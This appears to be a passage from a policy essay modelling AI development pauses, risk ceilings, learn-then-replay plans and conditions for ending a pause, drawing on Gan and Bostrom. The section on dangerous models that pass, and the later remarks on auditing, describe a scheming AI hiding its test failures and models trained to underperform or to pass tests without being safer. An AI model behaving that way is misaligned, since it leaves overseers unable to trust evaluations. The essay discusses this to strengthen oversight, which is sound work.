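(*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*),

where *h* is the monthly danger of operating the current model and *k* is the danger per unit of capability gained, both before any protection. Adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to *S* halves the hazard.

By the end of takeoff, the company has to be able to operate its strongest model below the ceiling, *c*. If *h* now stands for the unprotected danger of that final model, researchers need at least ln(*h*/*c*) of knowledge, so

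minimum time = ln(*h*/*c*) ÷ fastest learning rate.

In Gan's main scenario, *h* is 2.82 a month, a rate at which a catastrophe would occur after about 11 days on average. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% a month for each. Research therefore has to reduce the danger about 57-fold, which takes 4.05 units of knowledge.

At full speed, the company uses 5% of its compute for safety and removes 8.3% of all later danger each month. Using all its compute for safety would give safety 20 times as much, but because of diminishing returns the company would learn only 2.74 times as fast. At that rate, 0.236 a month, which is the fastest possible, the danger halves every 2.9 months. Meeting the ceiling therefore takes at least 17.2 months, in whatever order the company does the work.

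Gan allows each capability to arrive at most 12 months late, the time a rival might need to catch up. Takeoff takes 18 months at full speed, so the company has 30 months in all. The minimum of 17.2 months fits into that, but it would be 34 months if safety research were half as productive. The government cannot keep both promises if productivity is below 57% of the scenario's value. It might fail even above that level, because the formula leaves the company no compute for building the stronger models.

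### Learning first

Gan's "learn-then-replay" plan comes close to this minimum. For the first 12 months, the company stops improving its models and spends all its compute on safety. Its compute quadruples over that year. It can then follow the path it would have taken at full speed, exactly a year late, using an eighth of its compute for capability research, instead of half, and the rest for safety.

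This plan keeps both promises as long as research productivity is at least 69% of its value in the main scenario. At the main scenario's productivity, the plan leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% for full-speed development. At 69% of that productivity, the plan's risk is 8%, and the risk of full-speed development is about 88%, based on interpolating between the paper's figures.

This would leave customers without service for 30 months, and they would lose 13% of the value of five years' service. If the government could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as in the scenario, the company could learn for only 7.5 months and keep serving customers afterwards. The loss would fall to 4.1%, but the risk would rise to 8%. Measuring how well safety research works could therefore greatly reduce what customers lose in a slowdown. Between 57% and 69%, it is unclear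 from the model whether any plan would work.

Learn-then-replay depends on lessons from weaker models still applying to stronger ones. If half of that knowledge became useless by the end of takeoff, learn-then-replay would need productivity about 7% higher than in the scenario.

How much of the knowledge lasts also affects when a 12-month safety pause should begin. If all of it lasts, starting immediately is best, even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. If half of it fades, with the same rise in productivity, the best start is about nine months into takeoff. Waiting helps only a little, though, since the pause then reduces the risk to 27% instead of 30%.

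A ceiling can narrow the choice of start dates. With a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month and those last assumptions, the pause has to begin between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it begins earlier, too little of what researchers learn will protect the final models, and if it begins later, the company will already have broken the ceiling.

### What happens if the company catches up

Under learn-then-replay, the company holds back some of its extra compute after the pause. Gan also considers a company that instead restarts capability research with its usual share of compute, and so advances faster than before. In that case, a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff delays the end of takeoff by only 5.2 months.

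Such a pause reduces the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. The company spends an extra year operating a fairly safe early model, but it passes more quickly through the dangerous models near the end. A pause that starts after about month 12.8 increases the risk, because the company spends the extra year operating a more dangerous model.

The result assumes that an advance is equally dangerous at any speed. If companies made more mistakes when they hurried, catching up after a pause could make the pause harmful, which is the usual worry about compute overhang. The result is therefore weak evidence that overhang is safe, but it shows that a pause can reduce risk by changing where companies spend their time, as well as by giving researchers more time.

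### Fixing the dates or fixing the risk

A government that fixes how companies divide their compute determines when capabilities arrive, but not how dangerous they will be. If it wants to determine the danger per month, it can fix a risk ceiling instead and accept uncertainty about how long progress will take.

The table shows how this works in Gan's scenario. The rule on compute shares gives 7.7% to capability research and 25% to safety. Under the ceiling, companies go at full speed until they reach the limit, then slow down just enough to stay within it.

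| Productivity of safety research | Delay with fixed shares | Total risk with fixed shares | Delay with the ceiling | Total risk with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the scenario | 12 months | 16% | 12 months | 65% |
| Half as high | 12 months | 40% | 25 months | 82% |
| A quarter as high | 12 months | 60% | 52 months | 95% |

When safety research is weak, the ceiling makes catastrophe more likely than full-speed development does, which carries a 75% risk in every row. Even a low monthly risk adds up over time, and at 0.0492 a month the total is about 95% after five years.

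Much of the problem comes from how companies comply with the limit. At the scenario's productivity, learn-then-replay stays under the same limit with the same 12-month delay, but the total risk is 2% instead of 65%. Companies that wait until they reach the limit do their extra learning when their models are already dangerous to operate. A government could avoid this by requiring safety research early or by capping total risk over the whole takeoff.

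The delays of 25 and 52 months assume that full-speed development is equally risky however productive safety research is, so where research is less productive, the models are also less dangerous to begin with. If the models were equally dangerous in every row, the delays would be 33 and 76 months. At half productivity, the ceiling would then reduce the total risk, but only from 94% to 88%.

If safety research achieved nothing, companies under the fixed shares would still finish on schedule, with a risk about five points higher than at full speed. Under the ceiling, they could never finish, so the rule would become a permanent ban that nobody intended.

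Gan's results are also evidence against adding most of the time late in takeoff, as the AI Futures Project wants to do. Requiring companies to use older models for AI research adds time late. In the main scenario, a version of this rule that causes a year of delay reduces the risk by only seven points, compared with 59 for the fixed shares, because companies spend the added months operating their most dangerous models. Late delay helps more if safety research becomes more productive as AI improves, which the AI Futures Project expects, or if the danger continues after takeoff. But the fixed shares still reduce the risk by more in all ten versions of the model that Gan tests.

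All these figures rest on judgments. The 75% risk, the reduction to 40% and the 18-month takeoff come from the AI Futures Project's example, and Gan works backwards from them to find how productive safety research would have to be. Nobody has measured how productive it actually is. Some forecasts of the risk are much lower, including a 25% chance of AI takeover by 2100 from one group of forecasters and medians of 5–10% in surveys of AI researchers.

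A lower starting risk leaves the 57% and 69% thresholds unchanged if the ceiling falls in proportion. A 36-month takeoff lowers the thresholds to 50% and 59%, but it raises the share of five years' service that customers lose under learn-then-replay from 13% to 43%. The conclusion that a ceiling takes longer to satisfy when research is weak is more reliable than any of these numbers, because it follows directly from the formula for the minimum time.

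### Letting test results decide

A government or company could also decide when to end a pause as evidence arrives. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a version of Bostrom's model in which people test a system capable of superintelligence before launching it. They consider it equally likely that the system's risk is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%.

Safety research reduces the risk quickly after the system arrives and then more slowly. People run a new test each time the research removes another fifth of the remaining risk. The system's chance of failing a test equals its current risk of killing everyone, so a system with a 30% risk fails 30% of the time.

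Suppose the system exists today. Its average risk starts at 50% and falls to 40% by the first test, about two months later. People should lower their estimate to 24% if the system passes and raise it to 64% if it fails. After each result, they compare launching now with doing more research and testing again.

The best plan in this model follows a rule for responding to evidence instead of setting a fixed launch date. The table compares it with the best fixed wait. Waits are measured from when the system exists, and the second column shows how much risk falls each year outside the periods of rapid progress.

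| Time until the system exists | Slower rate of research | Wait without tests | Average wait with tests | Risk at launch without tests | Risk at launch with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 3.90 years | 5.05 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| None | 10% | 6.30 years | 4.23 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| 5 years | 5% | 1.30 years | 3.23 years | 20.2% | 17.3% |
| 5 years | 10% | 1.50 years | 3.03 years | 15.1% | 11.5% |
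| 10 years | 5% | 1.30 years | 2.05 years | 15.7% | 14.8% |
| 10 years | 10% | 1.30 years | 1.09 years | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 20 years | 5% | 1.30 years | 0.93 years | 9.4% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 10% | 0.30 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% |

Testing can shorten the average wait by up to about two years or lengthen it by up to almost two. In the second row, people without tests wait 6.3 years because the system might be one of the most dangerous kinds. With tests, they can launch sooner if the results are good. The average risk at launch rises slightly, but fewer people die during the wait.

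The averages combine very different waits. In the first row, the expected wait is 1.4 years if the system's risk was 1% when it arrived and 8.9 years if it was 99%, so a fixed end date would be far too late in the first case and too early in the second.

Even so, testing improves the overall outcome by at most 3.6% in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom attributes this partly to the weak and infrequent tests he assumes, which can rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Real tests could also help by showing researchers what to fix. The risks at launch are high because he counts only people now alive. Someone who cared about future generations could use the same tests with a stricter rule.

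### Dangerous models that pass

Bostrom assumes that test results depend only on how dangerous the system is, but a scheming AI could pass on purpose. Suppose that in the example above, systems with a starting risk of 50% or more hid half their failures. The average risk after a pass would then be 34%, but people who trusted the test would still believe it was 24%.

People in Bostrom's model remember every failure, but a law that ended the pause after a single pass would let a company keep trying until it passed. A system with an 80% risk has a 20% chance of passing one of Bostrom's tests, but a 67% chance of passing at least one of five if the results are independent.

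The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect companies making their models do badly on tests to disguise their progress. Auditors could train a model on the relevant tasks to bring out hidden abilities, and use other AIs to search the company's research for signs that it trained the model to underperform.

### Pressure on the people who judge

An assessment of existential risk relies heavily on judgment, so companies will press assessors to accept that their models are safe. The AI Futures Project admits that it is difficult to build an institution that can withstand this pressure. Governments could also misuse the process to punish a company they disliked, and the company would struggle to prove that an assessor was biased. Compute shares are easier to defend, because the same percentages apply to everyone.

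To make their estimates, assessors would have to agree on what counts as an irreversible takeover. It might mean that more than a billion people had died, or that a company's chief executive could no longer switch off its data centres. Assessors would find it easier to agree on whether the deaths had happened, but by then governments might no longer have the power to respond.

### Conditions that nobody can meet

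Suppose a law required 95% confidence that an AI would cause a catastrophe in fewer than one in 10,000 situations like those it will face. By ordinary statistics, researchers would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. They couldn't safely run even one trial that gave the AI a real chance to take over the world, so if the law accepted no other kind of evidence, it would be a permanent ban, however much researchers learned.

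Bostrom thinks a rule that allows superintelligence once it meets safety standards might be better in theory than a ban. In practice, he expects sensible and precise enough standards to be hard to write. Governments could resume development too easily if the standards were vague.

A pause might also continue after its condition has been met, because leaders could decide to wait a little longer whenever the launch date arrived. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares this to someone who has decided to swim but keeps hesitating at the edge of cold water. The delays could continue even if each leader was consistent, because those in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, and their successors would have their own reasons for delay.

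Competition would probably prevent endless postponement, so the risk of it is greatest if one country or international body controls the decision. Bostrom also thinks a moratorium is more likely to become permanent if it results from a political movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.

### Repeal before the condition is met

A strict condition gives opponents more time to repeal the pause. Suppose launching now carries a 50% risk. Researchers could meet a moderate condition in three years, reducing the risk to 15%, or a demanding one in eight, reducing it to 2%. Governments abandon the pause at a hazard rate of 20% a year, and the risk remains 50% if they do so before researchers meet the condition.

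The moderate pause has a 55% chance of lasting long enough, which gives an overall risk of 31%. The demanding pause has a 20% chance, which gives an overall risk of 40%. On these invented numbers, the demanding condition is better only if the chance of repeal is below about 6% a year.

That calculation assumes that research is worthless until it meets the condition. If researchers had reduced the risk to 15% after three years under either condition, a government that abandoned the demanding pause in year five would still benefit from their work. The overall risk would then be 28% under the demanding condition, slightly lower than the 31% under the moderate one. But this advantage would disappear if the demanding condition raised the hazard of repeal from 20% to 24% a year.

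Gan's scenario shows how rivals could lead to a repeal. If safety research were a quarter as productive as hoped, companies would need 52 months of delay to stay under the ceiling, but a rival might catch up in 12 months. The government would probably relax the ceiling long before companies could meet it.

### The case for demanding conditions

The main argument for a strict condition is that a government can still end a pause that has gone on too long, but if it ends the pause too early and people lose control of AI, nobody can correct the mistake. This argument is strong when the pause does little harm, but weaker for people who would die while waiting for treatments that AI might have provided.

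A pause with a demanding end condition can still be short. Researchers might meet even a strict standard within a few years if alignment turns out to be easy, while if it is hard, the pause lasts longer because the danger is greater. Governments that set an end date instead have to guess how hard alignment is before the research is done.

Supporters can also point to aviation, where the standard is far stricter than a 1% monthly risk of losing control of AI, even though a plane crash would kill far fewer people. However, aviation regulators can learn from a long record of flights and accidents, and nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence. The comparison is a good reason to want a strict standard, but it doesn't show that anyone could check whether an AI meets it.

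### How exit conditions steer research

Companies that want to resume work have a reason to pay for whatever research would let them do so. Requiring them to pass a safety test first would therefore raise the value of research that supplies the evidence to pass, such as interpretability tools that could reveal scheming and evaluations that outsiders trust. A method that made AI safer but produced no evidence of it would gain less value. Companies would also have more reason to train models to pass the test without making them safer, so assessors would need to keep some tests secret.

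Unlike a simple limit on speed, a monthly cap on risk rewards companies for making AI safer soon. The AI Futures Project expects companies would have reason to agree on safer kinds of AI, even if these were ten times less efficient. They would also benefit from better monitoring and from withdrawing a model that misbehaved.

But the AI Futures Project concedes that the cap may not adequately reward long-run safety research. A five-year project does nothing to reduce this month's risk, and if the company publishes the results, its competitors benefit as much as it does. A company that planned far ahead might still fund the project, because in Gan's scenario it will eventually need to reduce the danger 57-fold, and what it learns now shortens the delay later. That reasoning works only if the company expects the cap to remain in force. Governments could compensate by also requiring companies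 to devote a minimum share of their compute to published safety research.

A fixed end date favours projects that researchers can finish in time. If everyone knows that a pause will end after five years, companies have little reason to fund theoretical work that needs eight. When a pause lasts only until a rival catches up, security is especially valuable because it lengthens the pause.

If a pause can end only when scientists and the public consent, companies benefit from research that outside scientists can check and other people can understand. But they also benefit from persuasion, and a company might find it cheaper to advertise its safety record than to improve it. This is a reason to require independent scientific agreement as well as public support.

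The condition for ending a pause has the largest effect when it is the success of a long-horizon research agenda. If governments halted AI development until someone completed a mathematical theory of agency, companies that now see that theory as a distraction would need it before they could build anything more capable. Finishing it a year earlier would end the halt a year earlier, so even people who cared only about the benefits of AI would have a reason to fund the work.

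Making the end of a pause depend on a particular theory would be risky, because researchers might find another way to make AI safe and the pause would still continue. Governments could instead specify what researchers must show, such as that an AI will keep its goals after it gains power. Researchers could show this in several ways, but assessors would have to compare very different kinds of evidence, and companies would have more room to argue that theirs was good enough.
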